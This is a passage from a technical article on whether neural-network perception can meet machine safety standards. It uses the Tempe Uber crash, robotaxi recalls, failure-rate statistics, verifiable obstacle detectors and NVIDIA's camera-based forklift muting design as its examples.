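Even if a truck's lidar delivers a flawless point cloud that clearly shows a worker, several programs must process the cloud before the truck brakes, and any of them can miss the worker.

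Most systems start by filtering the sensor data. A filter that removes raindrops or stray laser light may also remove a distant person. Another common filter removes the floor from the data so that the network has less to process. If it deletes everything below 150 millimetres, it will also delete the outstretched arm of someone lying down.

The neural network may then fail to recognise the worker in the points that remain. It might have seen few crouching people in training, or it might merge the worker with the pallet beside them. Even when it recognises the worker, it gives the detection a confidence score, and the software discards detections that score below a threshold the developers choose. For example, a threshold of 0.3 might miss 1% of people and cause 20 false alarms an hour, while a threshold of 0.6 might miss 4% and cause one. A warehouse operator that loses money each time a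 truck stops has a reason to prefer the higher threshold.

Next, a tracker links detections from successive frames into one moving object. Trackers often don't report an object until it has appeared in several frames. At ten frames a second, waiting for three detections adds 0.2 seconds after the first. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 300 millimetres in that time. The tracker can also mix up two people who cross paths, or delete the track of someone who has been out of view for too long.

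Finally, the software predicts where the object will go and plans a path. A correct detection does not help if the prediction is wrong, because the truck will brake only if the software predicts a collision.

These losses add up. If each of the five steps (filtering, recognition, threshold, tracking and prediction) preserved the worker 99.9% of the time, and they failed independently, the whole chain would succeed with probability:

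*0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995*

It would fail about once in 200 encounters. The scanner standard allows a working scanner about one miss in 3.4 million.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did from the car's records. The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip.

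The radar registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 108 metres away. The lidar followed 0.4 seconds later.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
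| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. But the wrong labels did less harm than what happened each time the label changed. To work out how fast something is moving, a tracker needs at least two positions:

*v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)*

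Whenever an object's classification changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It couldn't calculate a speed from the one position left, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software assigned the object a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, and the car had the data needed to calculate this.

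The car could still have stopped before reaching her when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It was almost 50 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and 16 more at full braking, 42 metres in all. Each tenth of a second of delay would have added 2 metres.

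The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator to take over. The system did not alert her when the pause began. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

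The Nation Thailand reported that the official probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. A functional safety certificate for the lidar would have made no difference, because the lidar had detected Herzberg about 100 metres away, well before the car had to brake. In the terms of the functional safety standards, nothing had failed, and the crash exposed a functional insufficiency in the software.

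Volvo had built the car with a separate system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but it was off because it was designed to turn off during tests of Uber's software. Uber later changed its tracker to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Other driving software has since lost track of people. On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox suspended driverless operations and recalled the software in 270 vehicles. It told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that a vehicle moving off after a stop could fail to continue detecting someone lying right next to it (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025).

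This is the closest recent parallel to Tempe, because Zoox attributes the problem to a loss of tracking. It is unclear from the filing whether the sensors still had a clear view of the rider. A protective field would be a simpler safeguard because the truck cannot move while anything is in the field, so the system does not need to remember that a person arrived. However, the field protects only people who are in the path of the scan plane.

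Software can also detect a hazard and respond badly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it restricted where and when its cars may drive when such flooding is likely.

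Zoox recalled its software in the spring of 2025 because at over 40 mph a vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car emerging from a driveway and be unable to avoid it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*. In July 2026 the company recalled software in another 105 robotaxis because they might not detect and respond to heavy smoke near an emergency, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

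Misclassification affects driver-assistance systems too. Rivian's *ADAS OTA 2025.18.30* attributes an incident with one of its cars to a misclassification at very low speed. Rivian recalled 24,214 cars because their hands-free motorway assistant might fail to identify the vehicle in front (NHTSA, 2025). The driver was still responsible for the car, whereas a driverless truck has nobody to correct the mistake.

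The recalls show that such errors occur in vehicles on public roads, years after Tempe. They give neither the hours driven nor the number of people the vehicles encountered, so they can't be used to calculate how often the errors happen.

### Three million hours without a failure

It is hard to demonstrate by testing that learned perception is reliable enough for a safety function. Suppose a company wants to show by driving alone that its system has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the limit for PL d. If failures occur at a constant average rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is:

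*P(no failures) = e^(−λT)*

To have 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, the company has to drive for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

*T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10⁶ hours*

Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and a thousand robots would need 125 days, if none failed. A single failure would raise the total running time required to about 4.7 million hours.

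Nobody tests a safety scanner this way either, because demonstrating the nanoScan3's figure of 8 × 10⁻⁸ would take 37 million hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of the scanner's parts. No equivalent table lists how often a neural network will fail to recognise a crouching worker, so its failure rate can't be calculated the same way.

Large fleets can accumulate the hours. Waymo's 3,791 recalled vehicles would reach about 3 million hours in 33 days of continuous driving. Zoox's 270 vehicles would have reached only 1.8 million even if all of them had driven continuously for the nine months that the first tracking recall covers. Most makers of warehouse trucks have smaller fleets of any one model, spread over customers' sites.

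Even for a large fleet, the formula depends on three assumptions that are hard to meet. One is that the software stays the same, but Zoox replaced its software within two weeks of the scooter accident. Strictly speaking, the evidence has to start again from zero with each new version, although a company might be able to justify carrying some of it over after a small change.

The conditions also have to match those the machine will meet. A million hours on dry roads provide almost no evidence about floods. Waymo's recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so four years went by before a car met the flooded road that prompted the recall.

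A company that counts only collisions will underestimate how often its perception fails. If the network misses a worker who happens to step aside, there is no collision and perhaps no record. The company could also compare the network's output with the scanner's protective field, and treat each stop as a possible miss if the network had detected nothing in the field. This would work only for people the scanner can detect.

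If ten people an hour step in front of a truck, the hourly limit allows one miss in ten million encounters. By the same statistics, the company needs about 30 million encounters without a miss to show it meets that limit. A staged test with 10,000 encounters and no misses would only show, with 95% confidence, that the network misses fewer than about one person in 3,300. At ten encounters an hour, that could still mean a miss about every 330 hours.

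### Why more frames may not help

A network gets more than one chance to detect someone. Suppose it misses a person in 1% of frames and the truck can still stop if any one of five frames succeeds. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing the person in all five is:

*0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰*

This would be far better than PL d requires. But if the network misses a person in every frame whenever it misses them in one, the probability stays at 1%. The two answers differ by a factor of 100 million, even though the miss rate is 1% in both.

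Real systems fall somewhere in between. A simple model divides people into two groups. With probability *c*, a person is one the network misses in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual posture or a coat that reflects too little light. It misses everyone else independently with probability *q* per frame. After *n* frames, the probability of a complete miss is:

*P = c + (1 − c) qⁿ*

The next table keeps the miss rate in a single frame at 1% and varies only the share of those misses that are persistent.

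| Share of misses that persist | Missed in all 5 frames | Missed in all 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Unless persistent misses are a negligible share of the total, they determine the miss rate per encounter, and extra frames hardly reduce it. A rate of one miss in ten million encounters would require that no more than one in 100,000 of the network's misses be persistent. The company would have to show this by testing with many people in many situations, because a thousand more frames of the same person mostly repeat the same evidence.

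In Tempe the errors were strongly correlated. From the first radar detection until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, but with each classification it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. That period of about four seconds would be 40 frames at ten frames a second.

The correlation is sometimes weaker, because a moving truck's lidar sees a person from a new angle in each scan, and a leg that one scan missed may be in full view in the next. A company can measure the effect by labelling people in continuous recordings and counting how many the network misses for the entire time in which the truck could still have stopped. That count can't be calculated from a miss rate over shuffled single frames.

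### What a benchmark score measures

Published tests of lidar perception usually report a score called average precision, not a miss rate, and many use the nuScenes driving dataset. CenterPoint, a lidar detector that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2021, scored about 84% for pedestrians on the nuScenes test set. Later detectors have scored higher.

To calculate the score, the benchmark varies the confidence threshold. A low threshold finds more people but also produces more false detections. The benchmark plots precision, the share of detections that are real, against recall, the share of people found, and takes an average over the curve. It ignores the part with recall below 10%. Since precision can never exceed 100%, the highest recall *R* that a detector reaches at any threshold must satisfy:

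*R ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 × AP*

An average precision of 0.84 means *R* is at least 0.86, so CenterPoint missed at most about 14% of the labelled pedestrians at its most lenient threshold. It would miss more at the stricter threshold that a truck might need to avoid constant false alarms, but the average precision is not enough to calculate how many more.

This 14% can't fairly be compared with the scanner standard's limit. The nuScenes pedestrians are up to 40 metres away on city streets in Boston and Singapore, some of them partly hidden behind cars, and were recorded with a 32-laser lidar. The scanner only has to detect an unobstructed cylinder within a few metres. A network would do much better on nearby workers in an aisle, but the truck's builder has to measure how much better, using the truck's lidar in its mounted position.

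In other ways the benchmark is too generous. It leaves out people on whom neither the lidar nor the radar recorded a point, and no network could find those people. It also averages over four rules for what counts as a correct position, and the loosest accepts an error of up to 4 metres. With an error that large, a person in the truck's path could be reported as being in the next aisle.

A score of 100% would not establish a low failure rate per hour either. The nuScenes test set consists of 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving. If a system got through those 50 minutes without one dangerous failure, the formula from the three-million-hour calculation gives:

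*λ < ln(20) / 0.83 hours ≈ 3.6 per hour*

With 95% confidence, the system fails fewer than 3.6 times an hour. PL d requires a failure rate more than three million times lower than that bound. Benchmarks are useful for comparing networks, which is what researchers designed them for.

### Hazards that only learned perception can detect

Defenders of learned perception can reply that a certified scanner also misses people, including some it will miss every time. SICK instructs integrators in the nanoScan3 manual to prevent people from crawling beneath the scanner or stepping over it, and to keep smoke out of the protective field. The device is not suitable for outdoor use. It also cannot detect a person leaning into the truck's path above the scan plane, however low its probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

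Geometry gives strong evidence that 3D sensors cover more space. The Tempe crash gives some evidence of their reach, since Uber's radar and lidar registered Herzberg from 100 metres or more, over 30 times the maximum length of the nanoScan3's protective field. The benchmarks show that networks find most of the people in their view. Evidence that these abilities reduce injuries in warehouses is much weaker. Testing that would require comparing similar trucks at similar sites, with and without learned perception, and enough accidents to see a difference.

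Still, an imperfect detector can be worth having. Suppose that over several years, people lean into the paths of a fleet's machines 1,000 times in a way the scanners cannot detect. A network with a 5% miss rate, which is far too high for PL d, would reduce the undetected cases from 1,000 to 50.

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that AI can improve warehouse operations but should not be responsible for safety. This is a sensible rule for trucks on sale today, and it still allows a network to slow the truck or steer it away from people. "Never" may prove too strong if someone finds a way to supply the missing evidence.

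The benefit can disappear if the builder lets the machine drive faster because of the network's detections. With a 4-metre protective field, the outdoor truck from the stopping-distance calculations can travel at 2.5 metres per second. Suppose the builder raises the speed to 3.9 metres per second because the network usually detects people 20 metres away. If the network misses someone standing still, the scanner detects them at 4 metres and the truck brakes fully, but it still hits them at about 3.1 metres per second.

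## How can a machine use learned perception and keep a safety guarantee?

A machine can use learned perception and keep a safety guarantee if the guarantee still holds when the neural network is wrong, or if someone has established how wrong the network can be and how often. Engineers have four main designs for this.

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety scanner | The machine stops for anything in the protective field, at the scanner's PL | The person's body meets the scan plane | Limited speed, and stops for cartons |
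| Simple detector that checks the network | The machine avoids stationary obstacles above a certain height | Every solid surface returns enough light | A speed limit and some needless braking |
| Diverse sensors | All the sensors rarely miss the same person | Nothing blinds them all at once | More hardware and more false alarms |
| Statistical error bound | The error stays within a limit in a stated share of encounters | New encounters resemble the calibration data | Wider margins and a great deal of data |

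### A scanner that can always stop the machine

In the simplest design, the network chooses the truck's route and speed, but a certified scanner can stop the truck at any time. The scanner's stop outputs run straight to the safety controller, and no command from the network can cancel a stop. The truck then fails to stop for a person only if the scanner and the network both miss them:

*P(no stop) = P(scanner misses and network misses) ≤ P(scanner misses)*

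The inequality holds however bad the network is, even if it tends to miss the same people as the scanner. The builder therefore doesn't need to establish the network's failure rate, which would be very hard.

The network can still make the truck safer by keeping people out of the protective field. Suppose people would otherwise reach the edge of the field ten times an hour, and the network slows or steers the truck in time in 99% of cases. The scanner then has to react only once every ten hours. The rate at which noise makes the scanner miss someone at the first opportunity falls from 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. The builder can't claim this improvement in the safety calculation, because it depends on the network's 99% success rate.

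Designers can easily lose this independence by accident. Many trucks switch to a longer protective field as they speed up. If the navigation computer selected the field, a software error could leave a 1-metre field active at 2.5 metres per second. A truck with the delay and brakes assumed earlier would then hit a person at about 2.4 metres per second. The speed signal that selects the field therefore has to come from safety-rated sensors on the wheels.

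The guarantee also covers only hazards that the scanner can detect. According to EHS Today, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, and a scanner that stopped it when people came near would not have prevented the accident.

### A simple detector that checks the network

A 3D lidar covers far more space than a scanner's single plane, but it is difficult to process its data with software simple enough that engineers can work out in advance what it will miss. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out what Depth Clustering will miss. This existing algorithm uses only geometry and, like a safety scanner, does not have to classify anything.

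The lidar's lasers sit one above another, so in each direction the lidar records a column of points. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the ground and works upwards. At each point, it calculates the slope of the line from the point below:

*α = arctan(Δz / Δx)*

Here Δz is the difference in height between the two points and Δx is the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is close to 0° on flat ground and 90° on an upright surface. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, a threshold the researchers set, the algorithm counts that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

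Suppose one beam hits the floor a metre in front of a crate, and the next hits the crate 0.3 metres above the floor. The line between the two points slopes at 17°, so the algorithm detects the crate. If the second beam hits the crate only 0.1 metres up, the slope is less than 6° and the algorithm misclassifies the point as ground. However, it always detects a crate tall enough for one more beam to hit. The line between two points on the crate is vertical, so the slope rises from 0° on the floor to 90° on the crate in two steps, at least one of which must be 45° or more.

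From this argument, Bansal and colleagues derive the minimum height at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at each distance. Using the dimensions of the roof lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, they calculated a minimum below 0.5 metres throughout the lidar's 75-metre range. The guarantee therefore covers a standing child but may not cover a person lying on the road.

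The proof holds only if every beam that strikes a solid surface within range returns enough light to register, so it does not cover thick fog, dust, or some very dark or transparent materials. The obstacle must also be too wide to fit between neighbouring beams, which at 75 metres means about 18 centimetres. Finally, at least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so this lidar would need other lidars to cover anything closer than 6.7 metres.

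The researchers then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. They allowed it to overestimate a distance by at most 10 centimetres plus 5%. An automatic check found 163 possible misses. The team inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into more than one box, which left no misses.

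This is a good result, but the inspection covered only the failures, so it could raise the score but not lower it. Also, many of the obstacles were the same vehicles in successive frames. The test therefore provides little evidence about rare misses, and the guarantee depends mainly on the proof.

### When the detector overrules the network

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines Depth Clustering with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. Apollo's networks drive the car, and a separate program compares their detections with those of Depth Clustering. If Depth Clustering reports an obstacle that Apollo has missed, and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the program applies the brakes.

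Below a certain speed, this prevents collisions with stationary obstacles of a given height. The speed limit comes from the same stopping calculation as for a protective field. In the team's simulation, it was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h) for an obstacle 0.75 metres tall and braking at 7.5 m/s². A car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed, so the guarantee uses only about a fifth of the simulated lidar's 100-metre range. Farther away, the gaps between its 32 laser beams are too large to guarantee that it detects such a low obstacle.

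The researchers assumed a processing delay of 10 milliseconds, but the worst-case delays they measured for the detector and the checking program add up to 48 milliseconds. The longer delay would lower the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second.

They tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs, in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second from 10 to 100 metres away. In some runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's detections. In others, they applied the brakes immediately, as a best case. Below the speed limit, both sets of runs had the same outcomes. Some of these must have been collisions, because a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop and cannot avoid a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Above the limit, the runs with deleted detections had more collisions than those with immediate braking.

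The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. The checking program also releases the brakes once Apollo detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as one motivation for their work. But Uber's software had detected an object where Elaine Herzberg was, and its main error was predicting her path wrongly. A program that only checked for missing objects would probably have let the car continue.

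Fog can also invalidate the guarantee, even when the detector has no fault. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that reduces the lidar's range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. In dense fog, the simulated lidar would have a range of 1 metre, but its nearest beam meets the ground 3.9 metres away, so the algorithm would have no ground point to start from. The rule is probably too pessimistic because it ignores how the spreading of light already limits range in clear air. Still, the car needs a dependable way to recognise fog and stop relying on the guarantee.

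The main drawback is extra braking. In a run without deliberate errors, the car braked somewhat more than with Apollo alone, partly because Depth Clustering briefly detected obstacles that weren't there.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the idea to air taxis, using lidar to check whether a landing site is clear. The software compares the measured distance to the site with the distance expected from the aircraft's position, so the check also depends on knowing that position accurately.

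A neural network can also serve as the monitor. Lerch (2026) compares a detector's internal representation of an image with that of a large general-purpose vision network. A large angle between the two is a warning that the detector may have missed a pedestrian or worker. Most out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unfamiliar images, don't predict such misses directly. But nobody can derive from geometry what a learned monitor will miss, so it needs its own statistical evidence.

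### Sensors that fail for different reasons

Duplicating a computer protects against a broken chip, but two computers running the same software on the same data will make the same mistakes. A machine can instead combine sensors that use different physical effects, and stop if any of them detects a person. Multiplying the sensors' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if they miss people independently, which they don't always do, as in the earlier example of mud blinding both a laser sensor and a radar.

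Fog shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a lidar and a camera each miss one person in 1,000 in clear air and half of all people in fog, and that 1% of encounters take place in fog. Averaged over all weather, each misses about 0.6% of people. Multiplying these averages gives one joint miss in about 28,000 encounters. The correct calculation multiplies the miss rates separately for each weather condition *w* and then averages:

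*P(both miss) = Σ P(w) × p₁(w) × p₂(w)*

*= 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025*

The two sensors therefore both miss one person in 400, about 70 times as many as simple multiplication gives. Nearly all of these misses occur in fog. The next table compares adding another camera with the same weakness as a third sensor with adding a radar that misses 1% of people in any weather.

| Sensors | Joint misses if averages are multiplied | Joint misses with fog included |
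|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Lidar and two cameras | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 800 |
| Lidar, camera and radar | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 40,000 |

In clear air the radar is ten times worse than the second camera, but it reduces joint misses by a factor of 100, while the camera only halves them. The numbers still understate joint misses for all three combinations, because they assume that the sensors miss people independently within the fog. Someone in dark clothes, for example, may be hard for both the lidar and the camera to detect.

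Causes other than weather can also make several sensors or networks fail together. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail on postures missing from those recordings, and one power supply may feed every sensor. In the Uber car in Tempe, the detections from all the sensors went through the same tracking software.

To guarantee safety with this design, a builder has to know how often each sensor misses in each condition, how often each condition occurs, and whether any single cause could still make several sensors miss at once. Extra sensors also add false alarms. If each of three sensors stops the truck needlessly once every ten hours, the truck stops needlessly about every three hours and twenty minutes.

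### A statistical limit on the error

The fourth design estimates a limit on the network's errors and has the controller leave enough room for errors of that size. Conformal prediction is a method for calculating such a limit without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution, such as a normal one.

Suppose a company stages 999 encounters between its truck and a person, and records the network's largest overestimate of the person's distance in each one. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 990th, which might be 0.4 metres. If the next encounter comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 errors. The probability that it is at most 0.4 metres is therefore at least 990 in 1,000, or 99%.

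In general, with *n* encounters and an allowed failure probability *α*, the limit is the error in place *k*:

*k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉*

The brackets mean that the result is rounded up. The controller then subtracts 0.4 metres from every distance the network outputs. If the truck from the earlier stopping calculation had 4 metres to stop, it would have to slow from 2.5 to 2.3 metres per second.

If the network misses a person altogether, the error counts as infinite. With up to nine such misses in the 999 encounters, the 990th-smallest error is still finite, but a tenth miss makes it infinite, and then no margin is wide enough.

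The method needs a great deal of data at the failure rates that safety functions require. For a truck that meets ten people an hour, PL d allows one failure in ten million encounters, so the company would need data from at least 9,999,999 encounters to calculate a finite limit.

The labels also have to be almost perfect. The automatic check in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* applied a fixed limit of 10 centimetres plus 5% and required the detections to cover 75% of the obstacle's width, and 97.8% of obstacles passed. The researchers attributed nearly all the failures to inaccurate labels, so a company that used those labels uncorrected could not justify the same limit at 99%, however good its detector was.

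Even a valid 99% is an average over all encounters, so if one person in a hundred crouches, the network could fail for every crouching person and still meet the target. Successive frames of the same worker don't count as separate encounters.

The guarantee weakens when conditions leave the calibration data. Let *D* again be the total variation distance, this time between the old and new conditions. Then:

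*P(error within limit) ≥ 1 − α − D*

If light drizzle gives *D* = 0.1, the guaranteed 99% falls to 89%. In dense fog, *D* could be close to 1 and the formula would give no guarantee. The network might still perform well, but the company would have no basis for saying so without collecting data in fog. The company could calibrate separately for fog if the truck can reliably detect which calibration applies.

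### Cameras that switch off a forklift's protection

In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines safety hardware, software and inspection services. It includes the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, open-source software that uses fixed cameras to supervise robots. In the blueprint's main example, learned perception is used to determine when a driverless forklift may work without its onboard safety function.

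Lorry trailers are cramped, and a forklift's sensors may detect the walls and cargo as obstacles. As NVIDIA explains, the forklift then slows to a crawl or stops. One solution is muting, which temporarily and automatically suspends a safety function under defined conditions. Here, the condition is that nobody is in the trailer or near its entrance.

The perception pipeline uses neural networks to detect and track people and forklifts in the camera images. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, it turns their movements into events, such as a person entering a zone or crossing a virtual tripwire. For trailer loading, an engineer draws a tripwire across the trailer's entrance and a restricted zone beside it.

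A second program, the Safety AI Monitor, checks whether the images are usable. During installation, it learns each camera's normal range of brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour. It then reports a camera as invalid if the image stays outside that range, for example because steam covers the lens, or if the video stream fails. After a restart, it treats each camera as invalid until that camera delivers a run of healthy frames.

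The Safety Event Integrator combines events from several cameras, requires high confidence, and discards events that arrive too late. It passes the rest to the Safety Decision Maker, which applies a short rule. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, it mutes the forklift's safety function only if all of these conditions hold:

- The forklift has crossed the tripwire into the trailer.
- The count of people in the trailer is zero.
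- No person is in the restricted zone.

Otherwise it switches the safety function back on. It also does this after certain faults, such as lost communication, and keeps the function on until another controller requests a release and every fault has cleared.

NVIDIA can run the decision maker on a separate part of its IGX Thor computer that has its own power and clock and is built to support SIL 3. This protects the rule from many hardware faults. But if the cameras miss a worker, the computer will apply the rule to the wrong count even when its hardware works correctly.

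### Where the muting rule can fail

The published rule counts people in the trailer only when they cross the tripwire. If two workers walk in side by side and the software registers one crossing, the count is 1. When one of them leaves, the count returns to zero, and the forklift's protection can switch off with the other worker still inside. A brief missed detection can thus make the count wrong for as long as the missed person stays in the trailer.

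The monitor would not detect this, because the images could be perfectly sharp. In NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, "out-of-distribution" refers to measured image characteristics outside a camera's own normal range, not to scenes that differ from the network's training data. An image of a worker in an unusual posture under normal lighting would pass the check even if the network missed the worker. Lerch's monitor is designed to catch such silent misses.

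NVIDIA's accounts of a degraded camera also differ. Its launch article describes an alert that makes the decision maker reactivate the onboard safety function. The integration guide instead tells developers to discard events from an invalid camera, and lists the failure of all sensors among the faults that hold the system in its safe state. If one of three cameras fails and only that camera had a clear view of the tripwire, discarding its events could leave the count at zero as someone walks in. An integrator should cover each camera in turn and check that the forklift's protection comes back on.

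When the controller releases the reference software after a fault, the software resets its internal state. If that sets the count to zero while a worker is still in the trailer, the software no longer has a record of the worker, so somebody has to check the trailer before the restart.

The gateway that passes events to the decision maker sends a signal every two seconds to show that it is working. If the decision maker waited for three missed signals, about six seconds would pass, and a forklift moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 9 metres. The software has a separate timeout for old data, which an integrator would need to set much shorter than six seconds.

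Muting reverses the logic of a network that can only add stops. Once the forklift's safety function is off, a perfect scanner cannot help:

*P(no stop) = P(scanner misses or wrongly muted) ≥ P(wrongly muted)*

Suppose one person an hour walks into a trailer where a forklift is working, and the neural network processing the camera images misses one in 1,000 of them. The system would then wrongly mute the forklift's protection about once in 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the PL d limit. Not every error would injure someone, since the forklift may be at the other end of the trailer. But the network is now part of the safety function, so its misses count toward the failure rate that the guarantee limits.

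### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, inspected a safety concept for the trailer-loading example, according to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*. A safety concept sets out the hazards, the safety functions and how the parts of a system should carry out those functions. A concept can pass inspection before anyone has built a product or measured how many people its cameras miss, so the inspection does not certify that a finished muting system meets PL d or SIL 2.

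Another product page, NVIDIA's *Robot Safety*, refers more broadly to solutions "developed, tested, and inspected by TÜV Rheinland", although it again uses the term "safety concept" for the forklift example. TÜV Rheinland does not appear to have published a report, so NVIDIA is the only source for what the inspection covered. NVIDIA also expects customers to adapt the decision maker to their own equipment, and each adapted version would need its own assessment.

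In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was separately inspecting the underlying platform's IGX Thor computer, Halos operating software and sensor-connection hardware to see whether they were ready for certification, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*. A certificate for these parts would make it easier to build a safe muting system, but wouldn't show that the cameras detect people reliably.

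NVIDIA also says that its own inspection laboratory reviews customers' systems "independently". ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025) lists the laboratory as a Type C, or second-party, body, which may belong to a company with an interest in the products it inspects. Customers must still take the laboratory's findings to an outside certification body for final approval.

### Should AI be part of the safety function?

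Michael Bearman, chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics (MarketScale, *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*), opposes using AI in the safety function. He argues in EHS Today that an AI-based safety system has "no true fail-safe" because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. A separate layer with verifiable logic should stop the robot even when the AI misreads its surroundings.

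NVIDIA takes the opposite view, writing that "AI-driven safety is the key" as robots leave their cages and work in less structured places. Its strongest argument is that simple sensors have limits. A scanner on the forklift can't tell a trailer wall from a person's leg, or detect a worker around the corner. If such limits make a robot stop constantly, its owner has a reason to switch the protection off altogether, which could be worse than using cameras to determine when to switch it off.

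NVIDIA reports that Agility, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, is also incorporating IGX Thor and the Halos software into its own AI-based safety system for detecting people. Digit already works on logistics lines for customers including Amazon and Toyota, according to *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026). Agility is using NVIDIA's laboratory to inspect the robot's safety software and AI components before seeking final certification from an outside body, so the new detection system should not be treated as certified yet.

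A humanoid has more to gain from recognising people than a pallet truck does. It has to reach for boxes, so a protective field that stopped it for every nearby object would prevent it from working. Cutting its power is also unsafe, because a two-legged robot may fall on someone. Bearman cites this problem as a reason for caution, noting that such robots can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms).

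Bearman accepts AI for navigation, and a network can add stops to those of an independent scanner without weakening the scanner's guarantee. The remaining disagreement is about networks that can remove protection or that provide the only protection against a hazard. For these, the burden of proof should fall on the builder, and neither NVIDIA's engineering effort nor a concept inspection establishes the network's error rate.

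For trailer loading, a builder may be able to avoid the problem by putting a fence with an interlocked gate around the loading dock. Once a worker has confirmed that the trailer is empty, the fence could keep people out while the forklift works. The cameras could then provide an extra check that can switch the forklift's protection on but never off. The fence would take up space and slow people's access to the dock, which NVIDIA's design is meant to avoid.

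## What do laws and standards require when a learned system performs a safety function?

A robot maker that uses a neural network for a safety function has to meet the same Performance Level (PL) as with any other technology. In the European Union, it may also need an independent body to assess the network. But no published standard appears to define the tests that a learned person detector would have to pass to reach PL d.

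EU law states in general terms what a machine must achieve before anyone may sell it, and standards supply the tests and levels. Companies can usually choose another method, but they then have to justify it themselves.

### Standards for the machine

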